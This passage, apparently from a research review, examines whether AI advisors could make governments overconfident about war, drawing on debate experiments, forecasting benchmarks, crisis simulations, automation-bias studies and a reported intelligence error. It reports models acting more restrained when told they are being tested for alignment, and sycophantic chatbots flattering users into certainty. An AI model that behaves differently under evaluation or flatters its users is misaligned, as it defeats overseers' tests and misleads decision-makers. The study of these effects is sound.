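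The models' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% before they had seen any of the opposing case. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches, although hearing the other side's arguments should have lowered it. In 61.7% of the debates, both models ended above 75%.

Prasad and Nguyen then had each model debate an identical copy of itself, which removes any reason to expect an advantage. They ran three versions with 60 debates each.

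| Opponent and instructions | Average opening bet | Average final bet | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| An identical copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, but each model could see the other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| An identical copy, with the odds stated as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

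Telling the models the odds removed their opening bias on average, and no debate then ended with both models above 75% confidence. Their confidence still rose as they argued, however. A government can't use this remedy, because nobody can tell its advisor the true odds of a war. Prasad and Nguyen also asked the models to consider why the opponent might win. This reduced the rise in confidence during the debate to about three points (67.0% to 70.1%), but did little to lower the high starting point.

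Prasad and Nguyen used AI judges, but different judges disagreed about the same debate, and a single judge sometimes gave two verdicts on the same transcript, so nobody knows who won these debates. The main result doesn't depend on who won. Half of all debaters win, so well-calibrated bets must average 50% over many debates, whatever the debaters know.

Two well-calibrated debaters can both be more than 75% confident of winning a particular debate if each knows something that the other does not. Prasad and Nguyen overstate the case when they call this logically impossible, because each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. The evidence of bias is the models' average confidence, which private information cannot raise if the models are well calibrated.

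If these bets were two governments' estimates of their chances of victory, the opening estimates would add up to about 146% and the final ones to 167%. In the bargaining model, the two sides could settle only if their combined costs of war were at least 46% of the value of the prize under the opening estimates, and at least 67% under the final ones. The increase is perhaps more worrying than the starting point, because it suggests that an advisor might raise its estimate of victory as it works through a campaign and answers each objection.

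But a debate is a poor model of a war. The debaters had no evidence about which side was stronger, and their instructions made them advocates. An advisor estimating the outcome of a war would have troop numbers, maps and the history of earlier campaigns, and would not need to persuade a judge. The comparison is closest for an advisor that has spent weeks preparing its government's case or plan of attack. Human debaters are also optimistic. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

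The ten models are also long out of date, and several were small even at the time of the experiment. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The software and mathematics studies show that newer models can still be very overconfident about their own kind of work, but those models had no rival arguing against them.

### Good forecasters with no side to take

AI systems do much better at forecasting events they have no part in. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points,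 so the accuracy of a government's forecasts depends heavily on which system it uses.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. But the comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

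Football forecasts offer a closer contrast with the debates, because a match also has two sides. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged seven models' forecasts for 104 matches, and the probabilities broadly matched the results. For example, the models gave draws an average chance of 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were drawn. Neither team was the models' own, and the averaged forecasts showed no consistent lean.

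The evidence that taking a side causes the bias is suggestive at best. Other differences between the studies could explain their results, since football has plentiful records, averaging several models cancels some of their errors, and the debates used older models. No experiment has asked the same model the same question about a war both with and without assigning it a side. It is therefore uncertain whether a government would get a less biased estimate by asking its advisor which of two states would win without saying which one it serves.

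Having no side does not guarantee good calibration either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All of them were overconfident. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, was off by 12 percentage points on average, and it was the only one to beat a forecaster who answered 40% to everything, the rate at which the events happened. GPT-5.2 had the worst calibration when it used extended reasoning. The system that leads the Forecasting Research Institute's rankings does far more than answer a question. It breaks the question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A minister who simply asks a chatbot may get something much worse. (Whether a good record on such questions carries over to war is a further problem, because wars are rare and differ so much.)

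A model that knows a great deal may still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scores them separately on how many factual questions they answer correctly and how well they avoid guessing at the rest. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm's November report, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for accuracy, but that ranking does not show how often it guesses. The firm's overall index also gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding guesses, so a government that picked its advisor by its rank in the index could still get one that guesses.

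An AI advisor that doesn't know how many missiles the rival has left might give a number instead of saying so. The number could be too high or too low, so guessing does not necessarily favour the advisor's own side. But it hides from the leader how little the advisor knows about the enemy.

### Misreading a rival's resolve

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses a setting closer to a real crisis. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and then chose their own without seeing the rival's choice. Payne scored the possible moves from below zero for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

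GPT-5.2 erred in its own favour, underestimating its rivals' aggression by 43 points on average. Gemini overestimated it by 55 points, and Claude had almost no overall bias. Ignoring direction, the average error ranged from 85 points for Claude to 149 for Gemini.

Some of the worst mistakes were overly optimistic judgments of an opponent. In one crisis game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won the game. Gemini made a similar mistake in two games against GPT-5.2. In one of them, it noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of one.

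These are errors about what a rival will do, and a leader can make them even when they judge the military balance correctly. In the bargaining model, such a leader offers too little because they expect the rival to accept it. Payne asked the models to predict moves, so his results do not show whether the models overestimated their chances of winning.

### Readiness to fight

Much of the research on AI and war measures how readily models use force. That does not by itself show optimism, because a model can recommend war at poor odds or advise against it at good ones. In Payne's simulated crises, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Some escalated to nuclear threats or attacks because a deadline was near and they predicted defeat.

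In the bargaining model, optimism raises a side's estimated chance of winning, while indifference to the costs of war lowers the cost it subtracts from its expected gains. If the two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to 100%, there is still one division of the prize that both would accept, even if their advisors ignore the costs completely.

A taste for gambling can also rule out a settlement. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models choices between a safe option and riskier ones with the same average payoff. In a border dispute, the models chose to match the rival's moves instead of negotiating in 32.5% of cases when he described the dispute as a chance to gain, and in 74.8% when he described it as a threatened loss. The effect was weak or absent in a dispute over trade routes. A state that prefers a gamble to a certain share of equal average value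 acts as if fighting were itself a benefit. If both sides see themselves as losing, they might reject every settlement even if they agree exactly on the odds.

The stated chance of victory has a large effect on what models recommend. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to play a national leader in 640 versions of five imagined crises, running each version 100 times. The model scored its readiness to invade from 0 to 100. Raising the stated chance of a quick victory from 30% or less to 70% or more added about 23 points to the score. Strong support at home added about 26, while heavy military losses and heavy civilian losses each generally lowered it by 5 to 10. Other models of the time mostly gave similar weight to victory, but a high chance of it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet less willing to invade.

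Chupilkin supplied the odds himself, so the experiment does not show whether the model would have overestimated them. It does suggest that if a government asked one system both to estimate its chances and to recommend a policy, any overestimate would also skew the recommendation, and the leader would receive two pieces of encouraging advice based on the same mistake.

Newer models also give great weight to the chance of success, though less when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, collected 12,800 judgments from 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The chance of success, which he described as "high" or "low", was the most important factor for 17 of them. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the instructions, average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7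 to 7.3 out of 100, and it fell for every model. The chance of success remained the most important factor for only eight models, while civilian casualties mattered most for the other 12.

Chupilkin does not interpret this as deception, and the sentence was unusually blunt. Still, a ministry that tests an advisor before adopting it could see more restraint than the advisor will show in a crisis. The models in this study did not estimate the chance of victory, so nobody has checked whether such estimates change under test.

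Simple instructions can also make a model less ready to escalate. Elbaum and Panter ran a 14-day war game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Its average escalation score fell by 28% when they asked it to think about how to balance its aims against the risk of provoking its rivals, and by 57% when they asked it to think about de-escalation. They also describe an earlier war game in which GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human approval, escalated most. Training on human approval might therefore make a model slower to recommend force and, if the research Joshi cites is right, more certain of the odds it gives. The same advisor could then give a leader cautious advice and an inflated estimate of the chance of victory, and the leader might act on the estimate.

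## How leaders come to trust, ignore or avoid an advisor's estimate

An estimate of the chance of victory affects a crisis only if it changes what the leader believes. A leader may accept it without checking it, accept it only when it is welcome, overrule it, or never ask for it. Researchers cannot run experiments on heads of government in a crisis, so the evidence comes from studies of cadets and members of the public doing simpler tasks, and of past decisions about war.

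### Accepting advice unchecked

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft, a task people could get right without AI. Those who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a little, as many heads of government probably do, were the most likely to rely on it too much.

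In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and it was right or wrong at random.

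In the five easier rounds, people could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the young civilians did so in 9.0%. These figures understate how often bad advice misled people, because they also cover trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

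The researchers think military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. But the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than guessing. The adjusted rates account for practice scores, but the cadets may have taken the exercise more seriously.

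The researchers told participants that the source of the advice either had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, and it mattered little whether that source was a person or a machine. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of sensible trust. But the source described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. The cadets could not have known this, and a minister whose officials call an advisor "extensively tested" may be in the same position.

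A good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Leaders might therefore check an advisor's estimate about a war less carefully if the advisor has been right about troop movements and fuel supplies for a year.

A government deciding on war has a large staff and more than ten seconds, so it could check far more than the cadets did, but it has no guide that contains the right answer.

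### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified intercepts, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

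US forces began to prepare an interception. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials only then looked harder at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

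One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN's whole account rests on four anonymous people. Other outlets, including the Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat it without adding witnesses.

If the account is right, the officers who prepared the interception, unlike the cadets, apparently did not know that their advice came from an AI, and they trusted the report as they would have trusted any other in that format. An AI's estimate of victory could reach a leader in the same way, inside a paper from the general staff. A leader who was very sceptical of AI might still believe the estimate, because they would consider it as reliable as the generals.

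According to Schuler, CNN also found that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the war began, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

In another error that nobody caught in time, a strike on the first day of the war hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026) writes in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed. Larry Lewis, a former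 government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

### Accepting only welcome advice

Leaders check some advice, but they may be much stricter with advice they dislike. In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon reviewed the biases that psychologists had documented over several decades. They concluded that all of them helped hawks, the advisors who favour force and distrust concessions, in debates about war.

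Some of these biases affect how people judge their odds of winning. People overrate their own abilities and their control over events, so they are receptive to a general who promises a quick victory. Other biases affect how they see the enemy. People tend to blame a rival's hostile acts on its character and their own on circumstances, and they value an offer less because the rival made it. Kahneman and Renshon cite an experiment in which Israelis thought less of their own government's peace plan when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

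People also gamble to avoid a certain loss. Given a choice between losing $890 for sure and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most people take the gamble, even though it costs them $900 on average. A leader who is losing a war faces a similar choice. An advisor's estimate of a 10% chance of escaping defeat might encourage such a leader to fight on, even if the estimate is accurate.

Kahneman and Renshon argue that hawks are more persuasive than they deserve to be, not that they are usually wrong. Their list of biases may be incomplete, and it does not show how strongly each one acts on a real leader. Kahn and colleagues mention research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which ought to help doves.

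A preference for good news can create mutual optimism even if both advisors are unbiased. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and each has an advisor that is equally likely to put its own side's chance of winning at 35%, 50% or 65%, so its errors cancel out on average. If each leader believes the 65% but dismisses the 35% as defeatist and stays at 50%, their two estimates add up to 110% on average and never to less than 100%. If the war's combined costs are a tenth of the prize, no settlement is acceptable to both leaders in five cases out of nine. If they always believed their advisors, this would be true in three cases out of nine.

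An AI advisor makes this habit cheaper. A leader who dislikes a report from the intelligence services has to wait weeks for another one, but can put a question to an AI again in slightly different words within a minute. In the same example, a leader who asks three times and keeps the best answer ends up with 65% about 70% of the time. (This assumes that the three errors are independent. A single model would probably repeat many of its mistakes, so the real effect of asking again would be smaller.)

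### Flattering advice and certainty

A leader with a sycophantic advisor does not have to ask again to get an agreeable answer. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Short conversations about politics with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People also thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one was heavily biased. A leader who reacted this way would trust the advisor because it agreed with them, even though its tendency to agree is a reason to doubt it.

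The results were similar when people discussed quarrels in their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. A sycophantic chatbot raised users' belief that they were right by 1.08 points on the rating scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53 points. Users also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. The effect on their belief that they were right was stronger among those who already thought well of AI.

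Flattery can make people overconfident without any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with 557 people who had to discover the hidden rule behind sets of three numbers. Those who received examples that an AI had chosen to fit their current guess became more confident but rarely found the rule. An ordinary chatbot with no instruction to flatter had about the same effect. People who received examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often.

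Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that the enemy's army will collapse under attack, and that reports of desertion are twice as common in an army about to collapse as in a sound one. One such report should raise the leader's estimate to 75%, a second to 86% and a third to 92%. But if the advisor searched thousands of files for reports that support the leader's theory, it would have found three even if the army were sound. The reports are then not evidence that the army will collapse, and the estimate should stay at 60%.

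None of these experiments concerned war. Participants risked nothing by being wrong and had no colleagues to argue with, whereas most leaders have a cabinet. The effects in a real crisis could be much smaller, or larger if the leader consults the AI alone.

### Overruling the advisor

A leader could set aside an AI's forecast, as Japan's leaders set aside a forecast of defeat in 1941. People sometimes reject good advice from machines. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided it was not.

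Their own experiment is much weaker evidence of how common this is than it seems. They report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed bad advice. But the researchers counted anyone who didn't change their answer as having rejected the advice, apparently including people who had been right from the start. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the advice came from an AI in four of the nine experimental conditions, which makes about 524 trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. The researchers concede that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

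Overruling an advisor can also be sensible. During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson discounted the letters of his ambassador in London, Walter Hines Page, because Page was so openly pro-British. If a leader knows that an AI advisor adds 20 points to its own side's chances, the leader can subtract them and read a 40% chance of victory as nearer 20%. Unwelcome estimates from such an advisor deserve particular attention, because the true chances are even worse. To make this correction, the leader needs some idea of which way the advisor leans and by how much.

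Relying on intuition instead of the advisor's estimate helps if the advisor is more optimistic than the leader, but does harm if the advisor is well calibrated and the leader is as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey.

### Not asking

Leaders sometimes seem to avoid finding out how a war would go. One chapter of Lindsey's *Essays on Information and Conflict* offers a strategic reason for this. A government that investigates may learn that the war would be a disaster, and a rival that knows this will wonder whether the government still means its threats. Those threats may therefore be more credible if the government does not investigate.

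A simple example, not Lindsey's own model, shows why. State A threatens to invade unless State B hands over a prize worth 1. The occupation is equally likely to be easy or hard. After all costs, the war would be worth 0.5 to A if the occupation were easy and −0.3 if it were hard, an average of 0.1. The war would cost B 0.2 in either case.

If A knows nothing more, invading is slightly better for it than backing down. B can work this out, so it believes the threat and gives in. Now suppose that A commissions a study, and B knows about the study but not what it found. B expects that A will invade only if the study predicted an easy occupation. Refusing therefore gives B an even chance of keeping the prize and an even chance of a war, which is worth 0.4 on average (half of 1, less half of 0.2). B refuses, so commissioning the study reduces A's average gain from 1 to 0.25.

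Remaining ignorant is risky for A, though. If B refuses for some other reason, perhaps because it misjudges A's resolve, A goes to war, and there is an even chance that A would never have chosen that war had it been informed.

Lindsey applies his argument to the Bush administration's neglect of the risks of invading Iraq in 2003. Paul Pillar, who coordinated US intelligence assessments on the Middle East, wrote in 2006 that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment on Iraq until a year into the war. His colleagues had prepared some on their own initiative, and these predicted a long and turbulent transition.

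The case fits the theory only in part. Ignorance strengthens a threat only if the other side notices it, and Saddam Hussein was probably not following how thoroughly Washington had studied the occupation. The threat also failed, since Saddam seems to have doubted until very late that American troops would go to Baghdad. And if the administration had already decided to invade, it did not need a more convincing threat. It may have avoided the question because a gloomy answer would have leaked and cost it support in Congress, or because its leaders felt sure they knew the answer. The record would look much the same whichever of these motives was at work.

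An AI advisor that answers at once and in secret would remove the bargaining advantage of ignorance. In the example, B would know that A could refuse to commission a study, make its threat, and then privately ask the advisor the night before invading. A could promise not to ask, but B would have no reason to believe it. The threat would be as weak as if A had commissioned the study. A might lose some bargaining power, but it would avoid some disastrous wars if the advisor was accurate and A's leader believed it.

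Secrecy could also weaken the political motive for avoiding an estimate. A president who would never order an official report on the risks of an occupation, for fear of a leak, might ask an AI advisor instead. That conversation would still leave a record that somebody could leak or a court could demand, and it would exclude colleagues who might have noticed that the answer was wrong or flattering. A fast answer also doesn't help leaders who don't ask because they already feel sure. Nobody has tested any of this, and the effect would depend on which motive is most common.

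### Speed and scale in the Iran war

The United States used AI heavily in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that 20 people in an American army corps, using Maven, had earlier matched the performance of a targeting unit that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to O'Connor, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

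The strikes did not bring victory. By July the American commander in the region was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had nearly run out of designated targets. In August the strategist John Arquilla concluded in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with help from AI. In late November, after the Trump administration had declared victory many times, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

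Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war went differently. He said the targeting systems produce as many targets as possible but do not assess whether hitting more of them wins a war. Feldstein spoke in hindsight, and O'Connor does not report what odds American leaders had in mind before they attacked.

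None of these accounts of the war mentions an AI forecast of victory influencing the decision to attack. A government would probably keep such a forecast secret, so this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. The accounts do describe AI being used as a military tool. If Feldstein is right, the tool's performance encouraged leaders to expect victory without any advisor having to predict it.

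Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, warns that new technology encourages theories of easy victory. In the 1920s, for example, the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that bombers would quickly break a nation's will to fight by attacking its cities, but Britain and Germany both endured years of bombing in the Second World War. Two rivals can become mutually optimistic if each holds such a theory about its own new weapons. An AI advisor would have difficulty dissuading either of them, because few or no past wars would show how the new weapons perform.

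## What happens when an advisor's accuracy cannot be checked

The scarcity of past wars makes an AI advisor hard to judge, just as it does a new weapon. A government can count how often its advisor is right about fuel deliveries, but it has almost no wars with which to check how well the advisor predicts the winner. The advisor's perceived reliability can therefore differ greatly from its true reliability, r, without anyone noticing.

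### When both advisors promise victory

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the possible effect of that gap. Two rivals are evenly matched, so before hearing any advice each leader puts their own chance of winning at 50%. Each has an advisor that predicts the winner correctly with probability r, and the two advisors' errors are independent. War would inflict losses on each side equal to 0.1 of the prize's value.

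Both advisors predict victory for their own side when the stronger side's advisor is right and the weaker side's is wrong. If each advisor is independently right with probability r, the chance of this is r(1 − r), which is 24% when r is 0.6 and 9% when r is 0.9.

The outcome depends on how accurate the leaders believe their advisors are. A leader who believes the advisor is right 60% of the time raises their estimate of winning from 50% to 60% when promised victory. If both leaders are promised victory, their estimates add up to 120%, and an even split is still just acceptable to both. If they instead believe their advisors are right 90% of the time, the estimates add up to 180%. Each side then wants at least 80% of the prize, and all of these crises, which make up 24% of the total, end in war.

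| True reliability | Perceived reliability | Crises in which both advisors promise victory | Sum of the two estimates | Crises that end in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 24% | 1.2 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 24% | 1.8 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 9% | 1.2 | none |

The same advisors give the same advice in the first two rows. Only the leaders' trust differs, and that difference accounts for every war in the second row.

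In the third row, 9% of crises end in war even though both leaders judge their advisors correctly. Better advisors contradict each other less often, but leaders believe them more when they do, so an improvement can lead to more wars. If r rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and both leaders know it, contradictions fall from 24% of crises to 21%, but now every one of them leads to war. The share of crises that end in war falls to about 1% only when r reaches 0.99. If the combined costs were half the value of the prize instead of a fifth, two promises of victory would rule out a settlement only when perceived reliability was above 75%.

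The example ignores what each side could infer from the other's readiness to fight, which suggests that the other side's advisor disagrees. It also assumes that the advisors are not biased toward predicting victory or defeat. An advisor could be right 60% of the time overall by predicting victory in every war its side would win and in 80% of those it would lose. Two such advisors would both predict victory in 80% of crises. A leader who knew about the bias would raise their estimate of winning to only about 56%, and a settlement would still be possible. A leader who thought the advisor was right 90% of the time would not correct for the bias in this way.

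### Why trust may run ahead of accuracy

People tend to overrate AI answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 participants an AI's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants generally guessed too high. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates came closer to the AI's actual accuracy when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence.

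Those models are long out of date, and the questions came from exams and trivia quizzes. But the effect of length comes from readers, and a current AI advisor can produce a hundred pages in support of an offensive.

People may also assume that an AI that is good at one task is good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence that the abilities were not. A leader who has watched an advisor plan supply routes well might expect it to be as good at predicting when an enemy will surrender.

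People who trust an advisor too much can also end up checking it less, which makes their mistake harder to discover. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects that an AI helps with. A more capable AI improves the joint result if the worker judges the AI correctly. But a worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range of capability, a better AI makes the result worse. The model concerns firms, but a general staff that overrated its advisor might likewise cut back the intelligence work that would have caught the advisor's mistakes.

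### How many wars it would take to find out

Suppose a leader thinks an advisor is equally likely to be right 90% or 60% of the time. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6), and each mistake divides them by 4 (0.4 divided by 0.1). If the advisor is right 90% of the time, it takes about 13 forecasts with known outcomes, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 90%. It takes 8 with no mistakes, 12 with one mistake and 17 with two.

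A leader who starts out convinced of an advisor's accuracy needs many cases to begin doubting it. If the leader puts the odds at 20 to 1 that the advisor is right 90% of the time rather than 60%, and the truth is 60%, about ten cases would bring the leader to even odds. Telling 70% from 60% would take about 140 cases from the same starting odds. In the illustration, that difference decides whether a contradiction ends in war.

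Small and Singer's *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965* counts wars that killed more than 1,000 people in battle. No state fought as many as 13 such wars against other states in that period. France came closest with 12, and Britain fought seven. Each reaches 19 if colonial wars are included, but those would be a poor guide to a war against an equal. More than half of all states, 77 out of 144, fought no international war.

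Pooling the experience of every country would help only a little. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports that 95 wars between states began from 1823 to 2003, an average of one every 1.91 years. At that rate, an advisor that forecast every war would need about 25 years to collect 13 cases. Developers now replace their models within months, so most of that record would come from systems no longer in use.

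Even a war that has ended may not be a clear case. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* re-examined the standard list of 95 wars and found that more than 30% of the entries had an error in at least one basic fact, such as who took part, who started the war or how it ended. If the record named the wrong winner in one war out of ten, the 13 cases would become about 23. Governments also make scoring harder than necessary. Friedman notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that officials rarely state explicit probabilities and that the most important judgments are often secret.

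### What a peaceful settlement leaves unknown

When a crisis ends in a settlement, no one learns who would have won a war. If an advisor predicts victory and the rival then gives way, the leader may count the forecast as a success, but the rival may have conceded even though it would have won. In the illustration, when r is 0.6, the two advisors name the same winner in 52% of crises. Both are wrong in about 31% of those crises, and neither government learns of the error.

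The wars that happen are an unrepresentative sample. In the illustration, a war breaks out only when each advisor has predicted victory for its own side, so one is right and the other wrong. Each advisor is therefore right in half of its wars, whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, and a record of thirteen wars, or a hundred, would not distinguish the two values. A leader who counted successes would conclude that a good advisor was no better than a coin toss. Lindsey's admirals show a similar effect, since the number of guns no longer predicted the winner once both fleets had chosen to fight.

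Real wars have other causes, so the effect would be weaker in practice. But the count of 13 cases assumes a fair sample, and wars are not one. A related problem can arise even without a rival. Qi and Wang describe theoretical work by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they do not experiment enough. A government cannot reasonably experiment by starting wars that its advisor expects it to lose.

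### Choosing the most hopeful advisor

A government that cannot tell which advisor is best may still have to choose one. If it consults five and follows the most optimistic, it and its rival will both be told to expect victory far more often. Suppose that each advisor is right 60% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. If the government would lose a war, there is a 92% chance that at least one of its five advisors predicts victory. If both rivals choose advisors this way, both receive a prediction of victory in 91% of crises, compared with 24% when each has one advisor. For advisors that are right 90% of the time, consulting five instead of one raises the figure from 9% to 41%.

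Current models share many of their mistakes, so choosing the most optimistic of five models' forecasts would add less optimism than choosing from five independent forecasts. Choosing from five runs of one model would add even less. Leaders could discount the forecast if they knew how staff had picked it, but they may see only that one and not know that the other four were more pessimistic.

Choosing an advisor by its past record is safer, though a short record can also mislead. If a ministry tested 20 advisors on five past wars and they all guessed at random, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of them named every winner.

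*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how rankings can reward overconfidence. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster that treated one result as certain would have done very well or very badly, which gave it a better chance of finishing first than a careful forecaster that allowed for both. The same could happen with a set of questions about a crisis if most of the answers depended on whether an ally would intervene. The top-ranked advisor might be one that was too certain about the ally and happened to be right, and the government would then rely on an overconfident advisor in the next crisis.

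### From ordinary forecasts to war

Governments do have one large body of evidence, the scores of AI systems on everyday forecasting questions. The best systems now rival skilled people on these questions, but it is hard to know what their scores imply about war. The version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined had 3,353 questions on security and defence, of which 3,220 came from a database of armed conflict and followed a few templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase over a given period. An advisor could do well on these by projecting recent trends, without any idea of how one army would fare against another.

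Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that skill on forecasting benchmarks carried over to forecasting in general. Models have improved greatly since then, but better scores on the same kinds of question do not show that the skill carries over. Some systems may also have drawn on human forecasts found online, which would not exist for a secret plan of attack.

An enemy also reacts, unlike the weather or a commodity price. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that states at war learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deception and was still a great gamble, because French and British generals could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger was writing about how well a very advanced AI could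 fight, but the same unpredictability would limit how well it could forecast. When the outcome depends on a gamble, even the best possible advisor might justify only a 60% estimate. Weisiger also expects enemies to look for an AI's blind spots and exploit them, in which case an advisor's past record would overstate its accuracy in the next war.

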